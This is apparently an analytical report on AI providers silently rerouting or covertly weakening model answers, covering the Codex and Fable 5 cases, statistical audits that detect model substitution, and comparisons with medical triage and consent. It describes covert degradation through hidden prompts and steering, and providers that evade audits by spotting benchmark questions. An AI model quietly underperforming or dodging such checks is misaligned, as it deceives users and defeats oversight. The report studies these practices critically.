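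Account-level rerouting makes such errors hurt heavy users more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, each independently, and that users lose access to the model they pay for after three flags in a week. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests a week has about a 1.4% chance of losing access, while someone who sends 1,000 has about an 88% chance, even though the classifier is equally accurate for both.

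By April, according to Vaughan, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request, and users could run a command to report a mistake. He also quotes a banner that warned of multiple risk flags and slower responses but did not mention a different model. A user who saw only the banner would have expected slower responses of the same quality. Vaughan advises companies with compliance duties to allow for such switches in their records, because a session may have run on a model other than the configured one.

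OpenAI later moved towards letting the user decide. For GPT-5.6, Codex ran an extra check and offered a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI wrote on its help page that Codex would "not silently switch models through this control". What appears to be a later version of the page, which also covers ChatGPT, lacks both that sentence and the description of the retry button, so OpenAI may simply have removed the commitment along with the feature it referred to.

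### Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that let it answer requests about developing frontier language models, but less effectively. Requests about biology or cybersecurity were treated differently. Willison quotes the system card's original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that feed data to a model during its first stage of training, linking many processors into one training run, and designing AI chips.

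Anthropic named three methods that can weaken a model's answers without handing the request to another model. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change what the model does. None of these methods involves a second model that a label could name.

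Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations might have encountered it often. Assuming nearly all the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would have weakened responses to about 30% of their requests if they produced 0.1% of all traffic, or about 3% if they produced 1%.

The system card was an unusually explicit policy notice, since Anthropic stated that the safeguard would not be visible to the user. But Anthropic gave no event notice, so an engineer who asked for help with a training system would have received what looked like Fable 5's best attempt. If the advice was poor, she could not have known whether the problem was hard, the model had made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose.

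People learned of this case by reading the document, and nobody seems to have detected the weakening from Fable 5's answers. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and Goldman reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. If Anthropic had left the passage out, the safeguard might have run for months without anyone outside the company noticing.

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the safeguard "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

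Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve building AI. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this kind of work. He objected only to hiding the restriction, which he called a serious mistake.

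Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy within about two days. Flagged requests then got the same visible fallback as requests about biology and cybersecurity. The restriction itself stayed, which left Howard's complaint unanswered. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

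He also reproduces Anthropic's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it no longer triggers a notice. Anthropic said that such a safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner with very few false positives. It now called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

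The revised system card describes only the visible version of the safeguard, except in a short section on the model's welfare. Readers now have to find the original wording elsewhere, for example on Willison's blog.

### The model's own objections

In that remaining section, Anthropic describes two concerns about how the hidden safeguard might affect the model. Early prototypes made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning, and the company observed apparent distress. It then tracked outward signs and internal activity associated with distress, and found no increase in the launched version over the model without the safeguard.

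The second concern was that the safeguard might go against Mythos 5's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, partly by hand and partly with automated questions. Mythos 5 raised various objections. Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch, but does not say what they were or how it resolved them. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still expressed some concerns about it, which Anthropic does not expect to resolve fully.

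One objection may have been that published norms do not make a practice honest if most users never read them. Mythos 5 made this criticism elsewhere in the card, when Anthropic asked it about the written principles it trains Claude to follow, and distinguished "honesty-to-the-system" from "honesty-to-the-person". The model was not discussing the safeguard there, but its criticism is close to the human critics' complaint about a warning on a single page of a 319-page document.

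These answers are hard to weigh because nobody knows whether a model's stated preferences reflect anything it experiences. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The prototype failures are easier to interpret, and they suggest that covertly weakening a model can damage its reasoning in ways its developers did not intend.

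### What user reports leave unknown

These cases show that unannounced changes happen, but not how common they are. A forum thread doesn't show how many people use the product or what share of affected users post. Fifty complaints could represent 5,000 affected users if one in 100 posts, or 500,000 if one in 10,000 does. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of messages it rerouted in either of its cases, and the 0.03% for Fable 5 was Anthropic's own estimate. Vaughan concludes from the issue tracker that false positives in Codex were frequent enough to affect everyday work, but the reports there show only that some developers encountered them, not how often developers in general did.

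The known cases were the easiest to find. People will eventually notice a switch that changes the tone of a conversation or leaves a model's name in a log, but they may never notice a small loss of quality on difficult questions.

Complaints are even weaker evidence of what most users think, because people who did not notice the routing, or who approved of it, had little reason to post. Bellan described the reactions to OpenAI's changes in September 2025 as mixed, and one participant in Diana's thread defended the routing at length because he had seen GPT-4o encourage dangerous delusions.

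Users also usually cannot establish why a switch happened. In the same thread, one person insisted that OpenAI was rerouting messages to save money and pointed to GPT-5's lower price. Another replied that companies set prices for many reasons. Neither could see OpenAI's costs or the classifier's decision, so they could not settle the argument.

### Checking speed, labels and logs

The Codex user first noticed something was wrong because the tool slowed down. Speed alone is a poor test, since a slow reply could equally come from a busy server. In the OpenAI forum thread on GPT-5.3-Codex, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor, with no sign of rerouting.

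Records of the traffic between an app and the provider's servers are more useful. In the August 2026 case, the subscriber's browser log had separate fields for the model requested, GPT-5.6 Pro, and the model that handled the request, GPT-5.5 mini. The user who got GPT-5.4 found a similar pair of fields in an export of his ChatGPT data. Developers can check the model field in each API response.

Checking the response field that names the model takes one request and no statistics, but it depends on the provider filling in the field accurately. It detected OpenAI's unannounced switches because the company's systems kept recording them. It would not have detected Fable 5's hidden safeguard, because Fable 5 was still the model that answered.

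### Comparing outputs statistically

An auditor who doubts that a service is running the model it names can test the service's answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one method. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. The prompts must be repeated because language models choose words partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers.

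Their best-performing approach uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts with a simple score for how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which their text matches. The auditor averages this score over pairs of answers from the service, over pairs from the genuine copy, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each. The squared discrepancy is

(average within the service) + (average within the genuine copy) − 2 × (average of mixed pairs).

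If the averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, the squared discrepancy is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.35, or 0.12. If the two models were the same, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. To check whether 0.12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets thousands of times and count how often a random division gives a value at least as large.

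With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, which included compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, adding a hidden statistical mark to its text, and training it further. Running the test twice on fresh samples would raise the chance of detecting a change of typical difficulty at least once to about 95%, but would also nearly double the risk of a false alarm.

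Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone would explain only one or two of these. Compression or a different technical setting can also change the distribution of answers, so the result does not mean that 11 companies secretly swapped the model, or that the answers were worse.

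### Switches that affect only some requests

Safety routing is harder to detect than a wholesale swap because most requests still go to the genuine model. If a provider sends a random share *q* of requests to a substitute, the distance between the service's answers and the genuine model's is only *q* times the distance between the two models. The squared distance is therefore multiplied by *q*². The chance variation in its estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the auditor needs about 1/*q*² times as many samples as for a complete swap. The table assumes, for illustration, that 250 samples are enough to detect one.

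| Share of requests switched | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 1% | 2.5 million |
| 0.03% | About 2.8 billion |

An auditor sampling ordinary traffic would therefore have had no realistic chance of noticing a change that affected as few requests as Fable 5's hidden safeguard did. But safety routing depends on what the request is about, so an auditor can send only prompts likely to trigger it. If nearly all of them do, *q* is close to 100% and a few hundred samples may be enough. Lex took advantage of this when reviewing ChatGPT, trying different kinds of message to see which ones caused a switch.

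Targeted testing looks like misuse because it sends a stream of suspicious prompts. In Codex, this could have led OpenAI to reroute the auditor's whole account, and her results would then have shown how flagged users are treated instead of ordinary ones. To avoid this, she would need to use several accounts and mix the test prompts with normal work.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that try to avoid detection by compressing the model, switching only some requests at random, or recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the genuine model. Tests that used only the text of the answers worked poorly when changes were subtle or the provider adapted to the test. Comparing log probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word it wrote, gave stronger evidence. A single answer provides hundreds of them, so small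 differences show up sooner, but many providers do not release them.

### When there is no genuine copy to compare

Gao and colleagues could test Llama services because Meta publishes the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex or Fable 5, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare against. Outsiders could compare ChatGPT with the same model in the API, but the two may receive different hidden instructions, so a difference in their answers would not prove a switch. They could also compare this week's answers with last month's to detect a change, but they could not tell whether it came from a safeguard, a routine update or a new setting.

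Silent degradation adds another difficulty, because testers must work out whether a model answered at full capability rather than which model answered. The natural comparison for Fable 5 would have been Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which only vetted organisations could use. If one of them had run both models on frontier AI development tasks, and the hidden safeguard had cut Fable 5's success rate from 70% to 50%, it would have needed about 90 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the safeguard had fired on only a quarter of the tasks, the average drop would have been 5 points, and the same chance of detection would have required nearly 1,400 tasks per model.

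An ordinary user might disguise the purpose of a task, for instance by describing a language-model training system as one for weather forecasts. Better answers to the disguised version would suggest that a safeguard was weakening answers to the original, though the new wording might also have made the task easier.

Cai and colleagues suggest a hardware solution for providers willing to cooperate. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement of exactly which program and data it loaded. A user could check the signature to learn which model had run, without collecting samples. The provider would have to adopt the hardware and accept some loss of speed. For a safeguard like Fable 5's, the signed statement would also have to cover the hidden instructions and any steering, because neither changes the model's weights.

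## How medicine escalates cases and tells patients who is treating them

Hospitals also must decide which cases to pass to a different decision-maker, and they often learn afterwards whether they were right. Scans and surgery show how badly a crash victim was hurt, and years of follow-up show which cancers a screening programme missed. Medicine therefore has measured rates of both unnecessary escalations and missed cases, while AI providers have published few. Courts and regulators have spent decades working out what patients should know about their treatment and who provides it.

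### Why trauma teams accept so many false alarms

When an ambulance brings in an injured person, someone has to decide whether to call the trauma team, a group of specialists who drop other work to meet the patient on arrival. Over-triage means calling the team for someone whose injuries turn out to be minor. Under-triage means failing to call it for someone with severe injuries.

The American College of Surgeons recommends keeping under-triage below 5%, but suggests that over-triage of 25–35% is typical. The American Association for the Surgery of Trauma explains that the college's criteria deliberately capture some patients who don't need the trauma team in order to miss fewer who do. Anthropic uses a safety margin for the same reason.

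According to *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, a severely injured patient who doesn't get the team may lose the benefit of immediate expert resuscitation, whereas over-triage doesn't directly make a patient less safe. But over-triage uses up staff and money, and can leave fewer ambulances for everyone else. AAST cites an estimate that over-triage in one study cost more than $130 million, and warns that a hospital overwhelmed by false alarms may treat its patients badly. In 2014 the college lowered the top of its range for over-triage from 50% to 35%.

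Few trauma systems come close to these targets. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no inclusive trauma system in the world meets the under-triage targets while keeping over-triage acceptable.

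Part of the spread may come from how researchers calculate the rates. One evaluation of US field triage rules found that they correctly identified 85.8% of severely injured patients and 68.7% of the rest. Suppose ambulances bring in 1,000 injured people, 100 of them severely hurt. Hospitals using rules with that accuracy would call the team for about 86 of the 100, missing 14, and for about 282 of the other 900. Over-triage is then 31% of patients without severe injuries, but 77% of team calls. An AI provider has the same choice of denominator. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flagged only 2% of harmless requests, yet users making harmless requests received more than 95% of the notices.

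Rules for calling the trauma team also differ greatly in how many false alarms they cause for each severely injured patient they catch. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examined this over three years at a Swiss trauma centre. One rule calls the team for anyone who scores below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). Lowering the cut-off to 9 would have prevented 28 needless calls but missed another nine severely injured patients, or about three calls prevented for each extra miss. Another rule calls the team for people in cars and trucks based on the type of crash. Dropping it would have prevented 257 needless calls but missed another eight severely injured patients, or about 32 calls prevented for each extra miss.

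A hospital that considers one missed patient as bad as ten needless calls should therefore keep the coma rule and drop the crash rule. The numbers of missed patients are small, so the ratios are rough. But they suggest that a provider could gain more by examining each topic its classifier covers than by moving one threshold for all of them.

How staff applied the triage criteria mattered even more than the criteria themselves. Under-triage at the Swiss centre was 20%, but it would have been 4.6% if staff had applied the criteria correctly.

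### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a response

On ordinary wards, the danger is often a slow decline that nobody notices. British hospitals once used many different early warning scores, so the same patient could be rated more or less ill depending on where she was treated. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) set out to replace them with a single National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2.

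Nurses measure a patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. A normal reading scores 0, and readings further from normal score up to 3. Patients who need extra oxygen get another 2 points. The table applies the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) to an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman recovering from surgery.

| Measurement | Morning | Points | Evening | Points |
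|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 112 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 96 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 1 | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** | | **6** |

None of her evening readings is alarming by itself, but the total has doubled. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) links each total to a response.

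| Score | How often staff check | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Ward staff continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for any single measurement | At least hourly | The patient's medical team reviews her and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | A clinician or team skilled in acute illness makes an urgent assessment |
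| 7 or more | Continuously | A team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers moving her to intensive care |

In the morning, a nurse makes the decision. By evening, the patient needs an urgent assessment. If she were then put on extra oxygen and her other readings stayed the same, her total would reach 8 and staff would call the emergency team.

The original score's designers tested it before its 2012 launch on 198,755 sets of observations from about 35,000 hospital admissions. It was better than 33 other scores at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, would have a cardiac arrest, go unexpectedly to intensive care or die. About 5% of patients in a typical acute admissions area score 5 or more.

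Researchers have also measured how much extra work a wider safety margin would create. The original score treated a 3 for any single measurement as seriously as a total of 5. A later analysis found that escalating on a single 3 would increase the workload by 40% but detect only 3% more of the patients who came to harm, so the Royal College of Physicians downgraded that trigger in 2017. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparable figure for any of its margins.

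NEWS2's accuracy varies with the patients and the outcome. In *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*, a score of 5 or more flagged 61.9% of patients who died within a day and 24% of those who did not. In *A Real‐Time Prospective Evaluation of the Prognostic Accuracy*, which followed emergency department patients, NEWS2 flagged 97.8% of those who died in hospital within 28 days and 43.6% of the others. A hospital couldn't safely assume that either result would hold on its own wards, just as a safety classifier's error rate in one product is weak evidence of its error rate in another.

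Only 1.4% of the ambulance patients who scored 5 or more died within a day. Judging the alerts by deaths alone makes them look more wasteful than they are. Some of the survivors needed urgent treatment without being close to death, and others may have survived because they got it, so a useful alert can count as a false positive.

NEWS2 also has a separate oxygen scale for patients, including some with chronic lung disease, who have a form of respiratory failure in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Their target oxygen saturation is 88–92%, which scores 0 on this scale. On the ordinary scale it would score 2 or 3, and staff might give them more oxygen to bring the reading back to normal, which can be dangerous. Similarly, a classifier designed for the general public would rate a virologist's ordinary vocabulary as abnormal.

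### Martha's Rule

A score can miss a change that a relative sees at once. Suppose the daughter of the woman in the example visits in the morning and says her mother isn't herself. New confusion adds 3 points, which would raise her mother's total from 3 to 6, but only if staff recognise the change as confusion.

Martha's Rule gives patients and families in England a way to act on such worries. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021 at age 13 after her parents raised concerns about her condition. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also request a rapid review by a different team if they think someone is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Hospitals have to advertise the phone number for requesting a review.

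Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the outcomes of the first 13,481. About a third (4,336) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 574 led to a transfer, for instance to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Nearly one in five of the 13,481 calls changed the care of a patient who was getting worse.

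Staff were the most accurate at identifying acute deterioration, which was the issue in 60% of their calls, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. But families called so much more often that they identified 2,814 of the deteriorating patients, compared with 1,153 for staff. Many of the other calls were about real problems too, such as delayed medication or poor communication.

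Hospitals received only 1,180 calls under the scheme in March 2026, in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, although some wards had not yet introduced it.

For 2,255 of the calls about deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had already recorded an early warning score. In 81% of these cases, the score would not have triggered escalation, and 1,248 of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. The 81% is not the share of deteriorating patients that the scores miss, because a high score usually brings a review without a call, so most patients whose families call will have low scores. There is also no comparison group to show how many of the 1,248 would soon have received the same treatment without the call. A three-year national research programme began in July 2026 to study how the scheme works in practice.

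Ministers have meanwhile extended Martha's Rule. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced the maternity expansion in June, after a review found serious and sustained failures in care. Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. Healthcare Today reports that a pilot in seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

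### When AI and clinicians share the decision

CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is an early medical example of learning to defer. It works alongside an existing AI model that reads scans, and doesn't examine the scans itself. CoDoC compares the model's confidence scores and clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses in past cases to find the ranges of scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the model. If a new scan's score falls in one of those ranges, CoDoC defers to the clinician. Otherwise, it accepts the model's reading.

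The researchers simulated this on old records. On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system, in which two readers examine each scan and an arbitrator settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial models tested. Deferral could therefore help, but a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave once they knew that the AI had passed them only the difficult cases.

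The Swedish MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, tested a more cautious arrangement in which AI determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but at least one always did. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists in this group could also see the areas the AI marked as suspicious.

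Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. The false-positive rate was 1.5% with AI support and 1.4% without it. Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

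Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published that result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial used one AI system in one country, so other programmes might get different results.

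Google's g-AMIE (guardrailed-AMIE) interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice, including a diagnosis or treatment plan. It sends a physician a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician can edit all of this and decides what the patient receives.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated consultations with actors as patients. Primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also conducted interviews, under the same restriction against giving advice. Independent raters judged that g-AMIE took better histories than the clinicians, and that the final decisions were better when a physician had reviewed its work. The comparison gave the AI an advantage, because the clinicians were not used to interviewing patients without advising them. A study with actors also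 can't show whether sick people would accept waiting for an answer.

g-AMIE is not allowed to make certain kinds of statements, such as diagnoses, however confident it is in them. A patient who asks it for a diagnosis gets one later from a physician. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave out dangerous details, but no expert is available to provide them.

### Physician associates and the patient who thought she had seen a doctor

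In Britain, physician associates take medical histories, examine patients and help to diagnose them under a doctor's supervision. Most have a science degree and two years of further training, but they are not doctors. Their growing numbers led to a bitter dispute over whether they were replacing doctors and whether patients could tell them apart from doctors.

The death of Emily Chesterton, a 30-year-old actor, became central to the debate over physician associates. In 2022 she saw a physician associate twice at her GP surgery about symptoms including calf pain and breathlessness. The physician associate did not recognise a blood clot, and Chesterton died of a pulmonary embolism. Her family said she had believed she was seeing a doctor. If she had known she wasn't, she could have asked to see one.

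Halter, Drennan and colleagues (2017) had already found this confusion when they interviewed 30 patients who had seen a physician associate in general practice. Some understood the role, some were unsure, and some were certain they had seen a doctor. The patients had volunteered after returning a satisfaction survey, so we can't tell from this study how common the mistake was. Most described good experiences, so patients may be satisfied with their care without knowing who treated them.

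The government asked Gillian Leng, a doctor and former head of England's health guidance body, to review the role. Her July 2025 report found no convincing reason either to abolish it or to leave it unchanged. She recommended the name "physician assistant", distinctive clothing and badges, and a named supervising doctor. She also recommended that physician assistants not see undiagnosed patients, except under agreed national protocols. The review combined clearer labels with limits on the work because labels alone don't reduce the risk of missing a blood clot.

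The health secretary, Wes Streeting, accepted all the recommendations, and the NHS began using the new name, though the legal title could not change without legislation. UMAPs, a union for the profession, took legal action to try to stop the changes. Some doctors' leaders thought the changes did not go far enough.

Many patients did not know what an associate was, so the old title caused trouble even when staff used it correctly. Model names have the same weakness, because few users know how well each model handles their kind of question.

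### Informed consent and the narrow right to withhold information

British doctors once had wide discretion over which risks to mention. The UK Supreme Court ended this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because the chance of serious injury to the baby was much lower and because she thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

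The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The duty to disclose therefore depends on what the patient would want to know, not on what most doctors would choose to say.

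The court allowed doctors to withhold information when telling the patient would seriously damage her health. It warned that they must not use this exception to prevent a choice they think unwise. The obstetrician expected women to choose caesareans if told, but that could not justify silence, because it showed how much the information mattered to them. A separate exception covers emergencies in which the patient can't make a decision.

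In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell a patient about all reasonable alternative treatments, but not every conceivable one. The doctor can use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision.

In *Jones v Royal Devon and Exeter NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), an English court considered a case in which a hospital changed a patient's surgeon. Kathleen Jones had waited for a particular experienced surgeon to perform her spinal operation, and learned only shortly beforehand that someone else would do it. The judge found in her favour because the notice came too late to give her a realistic opportunity to refuse.

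### How far the medical comparison holds

Medical escalation usually gives a patient more skilled care and is meant to benefit her, whereas safety fallback gives a flagged user a less capable model, mainly to protect other people. A cyclist who is seen by a trauma team but has only bruises gets more care than he needed, while a student whose question is flagged by mistake gets less help than she paid for. Surgeons' tolerance for over-triage therefore can't justify a similar rate of false flags, even if both systems are trying to avoid rare disasters.

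A hospital pays for its own needless trauma calls, which gives it a reason to reduce them. A needless fallback mostly harms the user, and it may even save the provider money. AI providers therefore have less reason to keep false flags down without outside pressure, which makes it more important for them to publish targets for both kinds of error, as the surgeons do.

Missed cases are much harder for an AI provider to count. The MASAI researchers could follow women until the next screening, and trauma centres can check injuries after treatment, but an AI provider rarely learns what a user did with an answer.

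Medicine's approach to recourse only partly applies to AI routing. Martha's Rule can catch patients whom the score missed because they want help, but an attacker whom the classifier missed has no reason to appeal. User appeals can therefore correct false positives but not false negatives. For appeals to work, users must know they can appeal, and someone other than the original decision-maker must review the case, as under Martha's Rule. A provider would also need to check who was appealing, since attackers who are flagged can appeal too.

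Antibiotics are a closer match for fallback. Doctors hold back some of the most powerful ones, even from patients who might benefit, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that endanger others. The patient may get a narrower drug instead, but the label still names it. Naming the drug carries little risk because it doesn't help bacteria adapt, whereas telling users that a classifier has fired can help an attacker adapt.

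The consent cases support users less strongly than patients. Montgomery was choosing what would happen to her own body, and a user has no comparable claim to a particular model's help with a virus. But a provider can withhold the strong model and still tell the user it has done so. Doctors may withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health, but that exception doesn't justify hiding a switch, because it protects the patient, while a hidden switch is meant to protect someone other than the user.

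Medical confidentiality is closer to that situation. Britain's General Medical Council allows doctors to disclose a patient's information without consent when necessary to protect others from serious harm. They should normally tell the patient, unless doing so would be unsafe or impracticable, or would undermine the purpose of the disclosure. An AI provider that followed the same principle would tell users about its fallbacks by default and need a specific reason for each kind it kept hidden.

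## Experiments on disclosure and trust

Users may find it annoying to be told about every fallback, but they may lose trust in a provider if they discover fallbacks it didn't disclose. The best way to compare these risks would be an experiment on real flagged requests. The provider would send them all to the weaker model, show a notice to a random half of the users, and record who checked the answer, acted on a mistake or cancelled a subscription.

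No published study appears to have compared announced and silent fallback in this way. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who admit to using AI, chatbots that withhold part of an answer, a website that removes posts without telling their authors, and automated cars that malfunction. This evidence is indirect, so the direction of an effect is more likely to apply to fallback than its size.

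### Three things that "trust" can mean

In these studies, "trust" refers to three outcomes, and one can rise while another falls. Liking is how satisfied people are with a provider and whether they want to keep using it. Reliance is whether they act on an answer without checking it. Calibration is whether they check the answers that are likely to be wrong and accept the rest.

Suppose a weaker model answers 1,000 flagged requests and gets 15% of them wrong. Users check 20% of the answers if they see no notice and 60% if they see one, and checking catches every mistake. All the numbers in the table are invented.

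| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Answers that users check | 200 | 600 |
| Mistakes that users catch | 30 | 90 |
| Mistakes that users act on | 120 | 60 |

The notice lowers liking and reliance but leaves users better off. At the costs used earlier, 4 for a check and 50 for an undetected mistake, they spend 1,600 more on checking and avoid 3,000 in losses. But lower reliance can also leave users worse off. If the weaker model were wrong only 5% of the time, the extra checks would still cost 1,600 but save only 1,000.

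Researchers using a satisfaction survey would count the notice as a failure in both cases, and they couldn't tell the cases apart by measuring reliance alone. To measure calibration, they have to know which answers were wrong, and studies of disclosure rarely record that.

### When people admit to using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, two business-school professors at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments on disclosure with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports for the university in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that people in every experiment trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The effect held among people who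 often used AI themselves. Softer wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's work, didn't remove the effect.

Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detection tool. *The Disclosure Dilemma* found a similar pattern with public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the outset preserved the institution's credibility, but revealing it afterwards substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness. When the messages were of professional quality and carried no disclosure, audiences didn't suspect AI was involved. Users who get a fluent reply from a substitute model may likewise not suspect the substitution.

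Whether silence protects a provider's reputation therefore depends on how likely exposure is and how many people would hear about it. Suppose, for illustration, that a notice lowers trust by 18% among users who see it, that 5% of users see one, and that exposure would lower everyone's trust by 30%. Notices would then lower average trust by 0.9%. Silence would lower it by 30% multiplied by the chance of exposure, so silence is better for the provider's reputation only if that chance is below 3%. If only a tenth of users would hear of the exposure, the limit rises to 30%. Users uncovered both of OpenAI's unannounced switches, but these cases don't show how likely exposure is, because switches that stayed hidden can't be counted.

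The losses of 16% to 20% probably overstate how much a fallback notice would reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traced the effect to observers seeing the behaviour of the person who used AI as less typical of the job, the person as less committed to it, and the work as less authentic. Someone using a chatbot already knows that AI wrote the reply, so most of these doubts don't apply. She might still doubt the provider's commitment if she suspects that it switched models to save money.

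Schilke and Reimann tested their explanation with a vignette experiment, in which participants read a short fictional scenario and say how they would react. This design isolates the effect of the disclosure because everything else in the scenario stays the same. But participants have nothing at stake, and people who say they trust a designer less may still hire that designer.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

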